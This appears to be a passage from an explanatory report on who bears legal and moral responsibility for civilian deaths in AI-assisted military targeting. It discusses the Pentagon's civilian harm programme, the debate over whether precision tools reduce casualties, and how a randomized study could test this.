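ABC 17 News notes that the law makes commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use. The principle is clear but harder to apply when a commander reasonably relied on other people's work. After Minab, the analysts, the targeting staff and Palantir can each blame somebody else, and the commander can say that nobody warned him. Noah Sylvia, of the British defence think tank RUSI, told RTÉ that the big question is who will be held legally and morally responsible when AI makes a mistake in war.

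Palantir has some grounds for denying responsibility for the data, because it can't guarantee records it doesn't control. But a government that accepts those terms takes on the job of checking the data. If it then cuts the staff who do the checking, the data goes unchecked, and civilians bear the risk of errors, which the contract had divided between the company and the state.

Victims have little chance of winning in an American court. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because the deaths arose from combat. In 1996 the United States reached a settlement with Iran's government, agreeing to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. The families got money because their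 government could bring a case at the International Court of Justice, but a farmer's family in Tokhar had no comparable route.

### The civilian harm programme

After Khan's articles and the mistaken Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon tried to prevent such losses. In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, issued the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. It created a centre for studying and teaching civilian protection, placed specialists in the operational commands and required a shared system for data on civilian harm. It also required commands to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Khan's documents contain many examples of this bias. In one, rescuers who ran towards a bombed site were mistaken for fighters.

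In the formula's terms, the specialists' job was to show *W* and *B* to a commander who would otherwise mostly feel *M*. Hegseth's Pentagon made deep cuts to these staff before the Iran war. The cuts save the Pentagon money, but most of the resulting harm falls on people outside it.

Some work on civilian harm mitigation has continued. Admiral Cooper told Congress this year that Central Command was focusing on improving it, and in October his headquarters hosted a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some foreign allies. A symposium can spread good methods, but someone still has to apply them when choosing targets.

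The full programme might not have prevented these deaths. Al-Rawi died eighteen months after Austin issued the plan, and the military still had no record of whether AI was involved. The programme was also new and had not yet been tested in a campaign as large as the one in Iran, so there is little evidence of how many lives it saved.

### Whether precise strikes lower the total

Israel's military claims that its tools have, "if anything", minimised collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told The Washington Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could combine reports into a more rigorous picture of a target, but doubts that this happened,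 given accounts of hurried reviews. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, calls AI a game-changer for pace but not for quality.

Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, told Khan that precise weapons let a force strike in places where it would once have held back, such as a city street. "We don't use them to buy down risk for civilians," he said. Better information can likewise lead to more strikes instead of fewer deaths.

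Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, argues that the law is badly suited to large numbers of strikes because it judges proportionality one attack at a time. A thousand strikes in a day might each pass the test and together kill thousands of civilians. Hehir campaigns for new rules and her example is hypothetical, but the reasoning holds. Supporters of AI targeting can answer that a thousand lawful strikes should also bring a thousand military gains and perhaps an earlier peace. The war in Gaza makes an earlier peace less plausible, since it had already lasted 14 months when Misztal made the case for speed, although nobody knows how long it would have lasted without AI.

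Israeli records could help separate the effect of the targeting rules from that of the software, because the rules changed while the technology stayed similar. Israel used its new targeting software in an 11-day war in 2021, under tighter limits than in October 2023. From November 2023 it halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when they struck low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. If deaths per strike then fell sharply, the earlier, higher allowance was probably driving the toll. Other things changed too, including where people were sheltering and how many bombs Israel had left, so researchers would have to compare similar neighbourhoods and types of target.

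A planned test would give stronger evidence. A force could randomly assign half its planning cells software that maps civilians, while keeping the same rules and human checks for all of them. If 20% of strikes planned without the software killed a civilian, and 15% of those planned with it did, researchers would need about 900 strikes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The American campaign in Iran involved far more strikes than that, but investigators would have to use satellite images, local reports and interviews to find out what happened at some 1,800 sites, many of them in enemy territory. They would also have to compare the total number of strikes, in case the cells with the software attacked more often. And they would need a record of whether AI was used in each strike, which the US military says it cannot establish for the one that killed al-Rawi.
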